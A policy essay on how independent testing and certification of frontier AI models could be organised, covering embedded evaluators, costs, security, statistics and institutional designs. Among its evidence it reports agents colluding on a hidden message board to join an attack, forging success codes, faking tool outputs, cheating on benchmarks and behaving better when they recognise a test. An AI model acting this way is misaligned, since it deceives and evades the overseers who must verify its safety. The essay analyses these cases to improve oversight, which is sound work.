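| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Employees whom OpenAI approves, though Apollo can suggest others |
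| Publishing | Anthropic may remove only narrow categories, such as customer data | OpenAI can limit the evidence that Apollo publishes for its conclusions |

Under these terms, Apollo could report that it found no subversion in the models and periods it examined, but it could not responsibly say that OpenAI's models don't subvert their controls. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may at least tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain such limits as essential to the pilot, and it probably is, because readers could otherwise mistake an unanswered question for a clean result.

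Several researchers think OpenAI has fallen short of its pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would cover less than METR had proposed. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It seems fair to say, as Mowshowitz does, that the partners are credible and the work is valuable, but that this isn't the access chief executive Sam Altman promised.

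Employees can also stop talking to testers even when no formal rule restricts them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Either way, employees who saw colleagues dismissed may be less willing to tell a tester what worries them, so testers need a protected way to hear from people the developer hasn't chosen.

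A legal right of access matters more than whether the testers are competing labs or a single association. A licensed lab would have that right under the FRONTIER Act, while the planned Standards Authority would have only the access its members agreed to. If the law gave both the same right, an association could insist on it more safely, because a developer can replace a demanding lab with a less demanding one. OpenAI has already negotiated different terms with each of its four assessors.

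### The bill for six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best public example of what serious outside testing costs. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that they used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI supplied free. That is roughly $22,000 per person per day, not counting salaries.

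The money paid for reading the agents' records. OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, and around 700 joined the attack. They left more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Three people could not read all of this in six days, or even in six months, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents whose judgment METR describes as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

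Most of those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and some copies of that model had used the message board. OpenAI had to switch off filters that initially blocked the work, and it raised the investigators' processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. METR takes no payment from developers for such assessments, but it could not have done this one in nearly as much depth without OpenAI's credits, model and permissions.

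OpenAI also controlled the evidence and the scope. The investigators could not search the company's infrastructure themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and locked away even from its own researchers. The scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and the attackers' later break-in to OpenAI's systems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR could do neither with the main model here.

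To its credit, OpenAI invited the team back twice and gave it more data each time. The first set, about 285 transcripts, came from a search for signs of the intrusion. The last set covered nearly every agent that had used the main message board. METR says the extra visits substantially changed its understanding. If the team had stopped after the planned two days, it would have published a worse report without knowing it.

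METR acknowledges that it worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry influenced judgment calls during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. A tester that accepts no fee can still depend on developers for access, which gives it a reason to be gentle. A legal duty to admit investigators would remove most of that reason, because developers could no longer refuse them.

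Continuous testing would be much more expensive. At the same daily rate, 250 working days of analysis would use nearly $17 million in credits at one developer. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, a large sum for a non-profit, but credits for a year of such work at four developers would use nearly all of it, leaving little for staff. The cost could be lower, since prices may fall and few weeks will produce as much evidence as the Hugging Face attack. But developers are using more AI agents, which increases the amount of activity to check.

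An association with pooled funding could buy computing power for everyone, while a small private lab would probably have to ask each developer for credits. Larger firms can buy their own but have other business ties to developers. Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, directly and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Applied strictly, that rule would exclude some of the few firms big enough for the job.

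### Too few people

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (July 2025) described AI assurance, the wider business of checking AI systems, as fragmented and largely ad hoc. The embedded assessments have since shown how few specialist testers there are. METR has a team at Anthropic, has agreed to work at OpenAI, and investigates incidents at both. Apollo has promised OpenAI six people for four months.

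Six people are also too few to cover a frontier developer. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the one at large banks, but Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs notes in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that those banks have whole teams of resident examiners and procedures that have been examined for decades. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up if they read everything an employee can. Krell sells security services, but the figures from the Hugging Face investigation support him.

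AI agents can help a small team do more work, and will probably get better at it each year. For now, someone has to check the agents' work, which METR found hard because both the evidence and the agents' summaries of it were difficult to interpret. It is also uncomfortable to use a developer's model to investigate that same model's misconduct. A tester could at least repeat a sample of the analysis with another company's model.

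The shortage of experts favours a single association at first, because it could send the few available to whichever developer worried it most. But METR's position at both Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that a market might also begin with one dominant tester, which would lack the public duties that a statute could impose on an association.

### Why testers attract spies

Anyone who tests an unreleased model holds things worth stealing. A spy might want the version without safeguards, the developer's training methods, or the tester's list of attacks that worked. Some testers may also hold the model's weights, which Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes as valuable targets for attackers, including well-resourced states. Developers spend heavily on security, so it may be easier to steal from a non-profit with a few dozen staff than from the developer.

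METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which somebody stole a key for using public models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes neither exposed sensitive information.

The following figures compare one tester with several, assuming six developers and a 2% chance each year that a break-in at a given tester exposes all its clients' secrets.

| Invented example | Chance of at least one break-in a year | Developers exposed by each | Average exposures a year |
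|---|---|---|---|
| One association tests all six | 2% | 6 | 0.12 |
| Three labs test two each | 5.9% | 2 | 0.12 |
| Three labs each test all six | 5.9% | 6 | 0.36 |

The average is the same in the first two cases, so splitting the work neither helps nor hurts unless the testers' defences differ. An association could spend more on defence, but a state might assign its best hackers to such a valuable target. In the third case the average triples, because each developer has shared its secrets with three organisations. OpenAI's arrangement with four assessors carries some of this risk, but limits it by showing each assessor only part of the company.

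Whether testers work on site affects the comparison more than how many testers there are. If the weights and training code never leave the developer's building, someone who breaks into the tester's office can steal only reports and notes. Charnock and colleagues therefore expect embedded assessment to be more secure than remote testing of equally sensitive systems. The remaining threat is an insider who remembers sensitive information or smuggles it out, so they suggest vetting testers, separating them from unrelated work, restricting what they take away, and imposing cooling-off periods. Working on site also makes testers somewhat less independent, because a tester who uses the developer's laptop has to trust that the developer isn't reading its notes.

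### What a test score measures

The number of attempts alone can change how dangerous a model looks. A model that breaks into a certain system in 10% of attempts will usually fail and look fairly harmless if it gets one attempt, but with 20 independent attempts it will get in at least once 88% of the time. A search tool, a place to run code or more time to reason can raise the same model's score just as sharply.

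OpenAI's guidance on outside evaluations, published on 28 May 2026, recommends going beyond simple questions and answers because models now carry out complex, multi-step tasks (Ellis, 2026, *OpenAI Outlines Playbook for Third-Party AI Model Evaluations*). A certificate for such a model should therefore state the tools, number of attempts and computing budget allowed in the test.

OpenAI's tests of an updated version of GPT-5.6 in August show why test settings matter. OpenAI ran safety tests, such as those for forbidden content, at the models' lowest reasoning settings because most people use those. It measured capability at the highest setting to find the upper limit. Each choice is reasonable for its purpose, but a buyer who read only that the models had passed would not learn how often they produce forbidden content when they reason for longer.

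Cheating makes the problem much worse. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated count as failures, and at more than 270 hours if they count as successes. One reason to count them as failures is that cheating isn't the skill the tasks were meant to measure. But a model that gets past a test's rules has shown an ability that its overseers should worry about, which is a reason to count them as successes.

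Suppose a regulator required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. Whether GPT-5.6 Sol needed them would depend on how testers score runs in which the model cheated, a rule few outsiders would read. The lowest and highest estimates of its time horizon under different scoring rules differ by a factor of about 24, and running more tests would not narrow that range. Someone has to decide how to treat cheated runs before seeing whose model benefits.

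The benchmark in the Hugging Face case had faults too. Some of its tasks were unintentionally impossible, and the agents stuck on them were the most likely to start looking for ways to cheat. Within hours, agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that were meant to prove success. They didn't submit the codes because they wrongly believed the scoring system would read their transcripts. If they had, OpenAI's version of the test would have credited them with attacks they never carried out.

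The Center for Democracy and Technology has set out eight factors that outside assessment needs to be effective, and it regards the assessment of AI systems as an open technical and policy problem. Assessment is difficult partly because nobody can easily predict how people will use or misuse a system, and experts disagree about which risks matter most. A testing association could impose answers to such questions, which would make its scores comparable without making them correct. Two labs that scored cheating differently would have reported 11.3 hours and 270 hours for the same model, and everyone would have seen from the contradiction that neither number could support a certificate.

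### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than usual. Earlier work by Apollo and OpenAI found that awareness of testing and oversight affects how models behave. This doesn't require any intent to deceive. The model may have learned in training to be cautious in certain situations that look artificial, and so be less careful with a real customer.

A model's ability to recognise tests weakens good results more than bad ones. If a model does something dangerous during a test it recognises, the tester has still found a problem, but if it behaves well, the tester can't tell whether it would have done so outside the test.

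Testers can make the tests more realistic, or look in the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognizes a test. They can also examine what the model did on ordinary work inside the company, when it had less reason to suspect a test. Apollo plans to check both internal use and whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable, which requires deep access. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without such access, governments and outside evaluators might soon be unable to verify claims about loss of control.

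Competing labs have an advantage here if they use different tests. A single association's tests would share a style, and developers would see many of them over the years. Models trained on text describing old tests might learn to recognise new ones, even if the association kept every question secret.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose a tester runs a model *n* times and sees no dangerous behaviour. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing nothing wrong is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest failure rate that a tester can't reject with 95% confidence is the one at which this chance is 5%:

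*(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when n is large*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A tester therefore needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. The costs in the table assume an invented price of $50 per run.

| Clean runs | Failure rate could still be as high as | Cost at $50 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 10 | $1,500 |
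| 300 | 1 in 100 | $15,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $150,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $150 million |

A model that carries out a million tasks a day could fail nearly 1,000 times a day and still meet a rate of 1 in 1,000. For a failure that might kill people, the tester would want a far lower rate, and the last row shows that it can't establish one just by repeating the test. It would need other evidence, such as proof that a separate safeguard catches most failures.

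The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If a tester puts 30 questions to a model 100 times each, and the model always handles a given question the same way, the 3,000 runs contain only 30 separate pieces of evidence. The failure rate could then be close to 1 in 10. Runs can also influence each other directly. OpenAI had meant its agents to work alone in July, but hundreds were following a plan they had made together, so a tester who counted each agent as an independent trial would have been badly wrong.

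A record can also look clean when the run was not. At least 96 of the transcripts METR examined contained tool outputs faked by agents, and METR found cases its automated search had missed. These experiments were small, but they show that a model may be able to tamper with the evidence. If a tester detects only half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6/*n*, and the tester needs 6,000 apparently clean runs to show the same thing.

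Test recognition has a similar effect. If a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, only 300 of 3,000 clean runs show how it behaves when it does not detect a test. In those situations it could still fail as often as 1 time in 100. If the model recognised every test, no number of clean runs would show how it behaves in real use.

Even perfect test runs would show only how a model behaves under the test's conditions. A criminal, unlike an ordinary user, searches for the one phrasing in 100,000 that works and then uses it every time. For misuse, the number of hours skilled attackers needed to break the safeguards is often more informative than the failure rate on random requests.

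Evaluator shopping would also make test results less reliable. A model that fails 1 time in 1,000 has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. If its developer could secretly hire ten labs to run that same test and publish only the best result, the chance that at least one lab would pass the model is about 40%, even if every lab did honest work. A market of labs therefore needs a public register in which developers record each test before it begins. A single association would have its own record of every attempt, but it would need a rule against counting only the latest one.

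### Setting a pass mark

A pass mark needs a precise definition of failure, specified test conditions, a maximum acceptable failure rate and a required level of confidence. It also needs rules, set in advance, for handling cheated runs, faulty tasks and results the tester couldn't obtain. Without all this, a tester can only report what it saw and give an opinion, which is roughly what today's evaluators do.

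Even a simple pass mark must balance the risk of passing a bad model against the risk of failing a good one. A rule of no failures in 3,000 runs, meant to show that a model fails less than 1 time in 1,000, will nearly always stop a model that fails 1 time in 100. But a model that fails only 1 time in 10,000 would still have a 26% chance of failing the test through bad luck. If the tester instead runs the model about 4,750 times and allows one failure, it can make the same claim with the same confidence, and the better model's chance of failing drops to about 8%. The extra 1,750 runs protect the developer, so it seems reasonable for the developer to pay for them.

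Statisticians can work out these trade-offs, but the limit itself is a political choice, which a public authority should make under either design.

A certificate should also state how thoroughly the tester could investigate. It could use Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels, which rise from time-limited audits to continuous checking. A buyer would then know whether a pass means that the developer's documents looked sound or that outsiders tried hard to prove them wrong. The buyer would also see what the testing lacked. METR's ongoing access at Anthropic, for example, goes beyond a brief audit, but six people still couldn't rule out that a determined company was hiding something from them.

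When competing labs issue graded certificates, a developer will usually prefer the cheapest grade its customers accept, and many customers may read no further than the word "certified". The law could avoid this problem by setting a minimum grade for the most capable models and raising it as better audits become possible.

### When a certificate should expire

The Frontier Model Forum notes that a review describes a system at one point in time. A boiler inspector can expect most of what he approved to be there next year, but a developer may retrain a model, give it new tools or loosen a filter within days of the test. Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous as attackers find better ways to use it.

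Retesting everything after every update would be impossible, so the certificate needs to list which changes matter:

| What changed | What to retest |
|---|---|
| The developer trained the model further | Dangerous abilities and safeguards |
| The model got new tools, permissions or a bigger computing budget | Dangerous abilities under the new conditions |
| The developer altered a filter or monitor | That safeguard, by attacking it |
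| Someone found a new way around safeguards, even on a rival's model | The safeguards, using the new method |
| A serious incident occurred | Whatever failed, with the certificate suspended if the danger continues |
| Nothing known, but the expiry date arrived | A sample of everything, using current methods |

A developer could make 20 changes, each too small to trigger a test, and end up with a very different model. The tester should therefore compare each version with the last one it fully tested, not the one just before it.

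Charnock and colleagues would make embedded assessments continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and targeted investigations after serious incidents or material changes. They accept periodic reviews only as a stopgap. Current and proposed laws call for less frequent reviews. Illinois now requires large frontier developers to have their compliance independently audited once a year, and the FRONTIER Act would require an assessment every six months. Either interval is long enough for a developer to train a new model and use it internally between reviews.

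The current pilots at OpenAI end well before even those deadlines. Transluce's lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months, so any assurance they provide will start to go out of date soon after the assessors leave. An association with permanent staff at each developer could notice a change on the day it happened. A private lab could do the same under a long contract, and would have a commercial reason to look for changes that call for another paid test. The developer paying for the test would have a commercial reason to overlook them, so neither should decide what counts as a material change.

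## Designs that combine a central body with several testing labs

A central body could decide which changes to a model require a new test, while competing labs do the testing. US financial reporting already works roughly like this. The private Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the accounting rules, competing firms audit the companies, the PCAOB inspects those firms, and the SEC can punish companies that break the rules.

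AI certification could divide its roles in a similar way, because the reasons for centralising them differ. If one body writes the standard, buyers can compare certificates from different labs, and if one body keeps the register of tests, a developer can't hide a failed attempt. Testing gains most from several organisations, since a second lab may find what the first missed.

It is harder to decide whether one body or several should accredit the labs. With several accreditors, a lab that one rejects can apply to an easier one, but a single accreditor can shut a good lab out completely. Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports that Trump administration officials had been sceptical of the groups best suited to testing models. Many of those groups have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good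 and whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. An official who distrusted these groups could refuse them a federal licence, which might leave a state designation like California's as their only official recognition.

### Three proposals for dividing the work

In a piece for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen and colleagues propose that separately funded organisations handle safety specifications, test infrastructure and evaluation. AI companies' money could not influence how "safe" and "tested" are defined. Developers would pay for shared test infrastructure, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Public-interest institutions would evaluate the models. They suggest pairing RAND, a research organisation that has done classified work for decades, with the Center for Democracy and Technology, which specialises in civil and political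 rights. The two could coordinate the evaluators who already work in governments, non-profits and universities.

Industry money does less harm when it pays for shared equipment, though it could still do some. This equipment includes the software that gives a model its tools and limits how long it can spend on a task. If the software stops every hacking attempt after an hour, even independent evaluators will all miss a model that needs two hours to succeed. The people who write the specifications should therefore choose these settings, and evaluators should also be free to use their own equipment.

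A public body can also run some of the infrastructure. In August the US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched a secure environment for testing models on data their developers haven't seen (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). It begins with image analysis in fields such as quantum science, which is very different from testing models for weapons risks.

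Nguyen and colleagues would also have each developer commit both money and access for several years, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw. The access would include models the developer uses only internally. They would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring before certifying individual models, and state plainly that early evaluations carry only provisional confidence. That is honest, but at first a buyer would have no certification for the specific model on sale. They also don't say who would act when a developer fails, and the specifications would need continuing funding from outside the industry.

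In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms, fund them through an industry fee and assign their audits. The Gujarat experiment supports not letting clients choose or pay their auditors, though auditors there also faced rechecks. A clearinghouse could also help new firms get work without first having to please a developer.

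Garcia and Siegel Singh, like Thomas, turn to private organisations partly because they expect more political influence over federal agencies. But the government would directly oversee their clearinghouse, so a president might also influence which firms get the audits. Assigning audits by a published random draw would limit that influence.

The larger weakness is that the fee is opt-in. Suppose six developers each pay $10 million into a $60 million fund. If the two that expect the worst audits leave, the other four must each pay $15 million to maintain it, which gives them a reason to leave too. The government could counter this by buying AI only from developers that pay. None of the four main recommendations defines how safe a model must be or what happens to a developer that fails, so another authority would have to decide both.

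Fathom would make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks, which it lists as cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, loss of control, and AI that improves itself. Verification would be voluntary for other harms to people and property, with access to insurance as one incentive for developers to join. Fathom wants more testing labs in both tiers but thinks a competitive market suits the voluntary tier better, and it leaves open whether to use one independent verification organization (IVO) or a market. Its view of the voluntary tier is reasonable, because a chatbot that gives hospital patients wrong advice will do so often enough for buyers to notice, and a lab that passes bad products can therefore lose its reputation in time to matter.

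The voluntary tier could also make labs more independent in the compulsory one. By the earlier calculation, a lab with two frontier clients, each worth $2 million in future profit, earns more by being strict only if a lenient report has more than a 50% chance of being discovered. If the lab adds 100 small voluntary-tier clients worth $100,000 each, its future business is worth $14 million and the threshold falls to about 14%. The threshold falls this far only if a lab caught being lenient loses its licence for both tiers.

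A model that can hack could belong in either tier. It might help a thief take $50 million from a chain of hospitals or help an enemy shut down a power grid, and nobody can tell which without testing it. So the compulsory test has to come first, at least for any model that might be dangerous.

| | Council on Foreign Relations authors | Clearinghouse | Fathom's two tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | A body without industry money | The clearinghouse for auditors, nobody yet for models | Government |
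| Who assigns testers | Not settled, though the coordinating institutions could | The clearinghouse | Developers choose a licensed lab, unless the compulsory tier has only one |
| Who pays | Non-industry funders for the standard, developers for equipment and under multi-year agreements | Developers that opt in, through the clearinghouse | Probably developers |
| Who acts on failure | Nobody named | Nobody named in the main recommendations | A court or an agency, still to be decided |
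| What problem remains | Finding lasting neutral money | Developers can stay out | Deciding which tier a risk belongs in |

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers an independent standards board and auditors to a regulator under White House control. This design would protect the standard from politics, but a court, an official or a large customer would still have to act on the auditors' findings.

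### One model, two labs and a disagreement

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that knows a great deal about biology. A central body licenses five testing labs, picks two at random to test each model, and pays both from a common fund. A model meets the standard if skilled attackers try for 200 hours and fail to get usable instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. The delays and costs below are invented.

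| Step | Decision | Added delay | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The central body decides whether the model needs the full test | 3 days | Staff time |
| Draw | The central body decides which labs are eligible and draws two | 2 days | Staff time |
| Set-up | The central body decides what access the labs need | 5 days | Staff time |
| Testing | Each lab decides separately whether the model passes | 20 days | $3 million per lab |
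| Comparison | The labs decide whether they disagree about facts or about the standard | 7 days | $0.5 million |
| Ruling | A public agency decides whether the model passes | 10 days | $0.5 million |
| Repair | The labs decide whether the developer has fixed the problem | 14 days | $1 million |

If the labs agree that the model passes, the process takes 30 days and costs $6 million, half of it for the second lab. The second lab adds no time because both labs work at once. A disagreement brings the total to 47 days and $7 million, and a repair brings it to 61 days and $8 million. The delay may matter far more to the developer than the fee. If the new model would earn $5 million a day, the 17 extra days would cost $85 million in lost sales, compared with $1 million for the extra work.

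A developer could manipulate the draw by buying other services from the two strictest labs, because the central body must leave out any lab with a conflict of interest. With five labs, this would cut the number of possible pairs from ten to three. The central body should therefore bar licensed labs from selling other services to developers they may have to test.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the fund have baseline requirements for assessors, such as experience attacking models and strong internal security, and an updatable list of approved methods. An independent manager would also help with the antitrust concerns that arise when competitors pool money. The plan cites the AI Safety Fund, which the non-profit Meridian Institute initially ran.

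During set-up, the labs need a right to the access they request. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a partial precedent. It calls on developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" to give outside evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

Suppose Lab A spends 200 hours attacking a model and gets nothing usable, while Lab B gets a set of instructions after 140 hours by splitting its request across several conversations in two languages. Their results could differ even if both labs were careful. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that widening a test from a model to a whole system, and then to several agents, adds many more sources of variation.

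Two honest labs will in fact disagree often. Suppose that each has a 60% chance of finding a real flaw and a 5% chance of failing a sound model by mistake, and that their errors are independent. If the model is flawed, both labs find the flaw 36% of the time, only one does 48% of the time, and neither does 16% of the time. The consequences depend on the rule for combining their verdicts:

| Rule | Chance that a flawed model passes | Chance that a sound model fails |
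|---|---|---|
| One lab decides | 40% | 5% |
| Two labs test, and either can fail the model | 16% | 10% |
| Two labs test, and the model fails only if both fail it | 64% | 0.25% |
| Two labs test, and an agency settles disagreements correctly nine times in ten | 21% | 1.2% |

A competent agency does much better than one lab on both counts. But if the labs use the same equipment and methods, they will tend to miss the same flaws, so the second lab will add less than the table suggests. This is a reason to let labs use their own methods even when they share infrastructure.

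If one model in ten is flawed, the two labs will disagree in about 13% of assessments. Just over a third of those disagreements will concern a model with a real flaw, so an agency that always sided with the lenient lab would be right nearly two times in three but would pass a dangerous model the rest of the time. With twelve assessments a year, the agency would have only one or two disputes to settle. That is too little work to keep a good technical team, so the team should spend the rest of its time rechecking reports on which both labs agreed.

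Before the agency gets involved, the two labs exchange evidence and Lab A tries Lab B's attack. The attack works, so the labs now agree on the facts. But Lab A's biologist thinks the instructions leave out a step that a novice could not supply, while Lab B's biologist thinks a graduate student could supply it. They disagree about what "usable" means, which is a question about how much risk the public should accept.

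The agency rules that the standard is meant to stop a graduate student, so the model fails. The agency should publish that interpretation so that the next two labs apply it, which would gradually make a vague standard more precise. The developer adds a monitor that links related conversations, and the labs retest the model with Lab B's attack and variations on it, because a repair that stops only the original attack would be nearly worthless.

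In another memo, the Federation of American Scientists similarly proposes leaving the final decision to federal agencies. Its model is FedRAMP, a US programme in which outside assessors examine cloud services and federal agencies decide whether to authorise them. The Federation accepts that placing an assessor between developers and agencies takes time and money, but considers this manageable if the assessors are federally funded research centres, which already have secure sites and technical staff. One of these centres could repeat Lab B's attack for the agency.

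Keeping the ruling secret would waste much of this effort. Cato Institute (2026), criticising the White House's approach to testing, argues that the purpose of evaluation is to have someone other than the developer tell the public whether the developer's claims are sound. Under a scheme proposed by Nguyen and colleagues, the public would see an unclassified rating, the developer would get confidential findings, and the details of dangerous capabilities would be classified. The agency could then announce that the model had failed and explain how it interpreted "usable" without describing the attack.

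The law must also say what happens if the agency misses its ten-day deadline. If the model passes automatically, an understaffed agency will let dangerous models through. If the model stays blocked, the government can stop a product by doing nothing. One compromise is a single short extension, after which a named official must sign a decision and give reasons that a court can review.

### Which part to build first

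Legislators could start with one testing body while experts are scarce, then license competitors later. They could also start with the existing labs and later bring them under a central accreditor. Either way, those who benefit from the first arrangement will have reasons to keep it.

The strongest reason to start with one body is that it could train new testers. People probably learn to break a model's safeguards best by working with experienced testers. There are few of these, and a single body could have many beginners work with them. Its former staff could later found competing labs and use the same methods there.

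The US government took a small step in this direction in February 2025. Its AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI, chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The institute and Scale would develop the tests together, and Scale would run them. Scale AI argued in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* that governments would otherwise have to build their own costly testing facilities. Testing was voluntary, and developers could choose whether to share their results with the institute.

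Scale's main business was supplying training data to the industry it would test. Four months later Meta, a developer, bought 49% of the company and hired its chief executive. With only one authorised tester, a single deal can put the independence of the whole scheme in doubt. A law that begins with one authorised tester should therefore forbid developers from owning any part of it.

A sole tester could also become permanent without anyone planning it. After five years it might employ most of the experts, hold all the secret tests and have staff in every developer's offices. Officials would turn to it for advice on whether competitors were ready, and it would have an interest in saying no. Setting a fixed date for opening the market would therefore be better than promising to open it when competitors are ready. For instance, the founding law could require the sole tester to give a third of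 its assessments to other licensed labs from the fourth year, share its methods with them and let its employees leave to start new labs.

The best reason to start with several labs is that nobody yet knows which tests work. Labs that try different methods can expose one another's mistakes before an accreditor turns any method into a requirement. METR, Apollo and others also already work with developers, so starting with one body would mean merging them or favouring one of them.

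From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with California law must register with the state, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Registration mainly records who the auditors are and how they work, while the voluntary designation as an independent verification organization (IVO) is meant to identify the better-qualified ones. On 18 September, Governor Newsom moved some of the deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing IVOs inside frontier developers.

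The British Standards Institution (BSI) has begun assessing high-risk biometric systems, such as those that identify people remotely, although it does not yet have the EU designation needed to certify them. Until it does, its service only helps companies prepare for the formal assessment, Biometric Update reports. Labeling early assessments as provisional lets testers gain experience without implying official approval. But starting early is also a commercial risk, because requirements can be delayed. The EU has postponed the relevant ones by 16 months, to December 2027, and a small AI testing lab might not survive such a delay.

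Starting with several labs risks never getting central accreditation. The White House accord has no system for licensing auditors, yet its text says it "may make sense to codify" its recommendations later. If Congress wrote the present arrangement into law unchanged, developers would keep the right to choose their own auditors. They could defend that right by citing years of voluntary compliance, even if nobody had checked the auditors' work. The planned Standards Authority might qualify auditors, but then the developers' own association would be accrediting them.

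Some auditors would support stricter rules. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that a credible market would protect auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the AI auditors. Her firm already sells accredited AI assurance, so it could gain from mandatory accreditation. Established firms might also push for requirements that keep out newcomers, such as a minimum number of years in business.

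Past cases don't clearly show which arrangement is harder to change. OSHA opened electrical testing to new labs by changing its rules, while US accountants kept control of their own oversight until the Enron scandal. These cases suggest that admitting competitors may be easier than putting an independent overseer above existing firms, but the electrical example may not apply to AI because AI testers hold more secrets than electrical labs do.

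If labs start testing before an accreditor exists, the law can at least require them to keep the evidence that a later accreditor will need. California requires registered auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. An accreditor created in 2032 could compare three years of an auditor's reports with what the audited systems later did before deciding whether to license the auditor.
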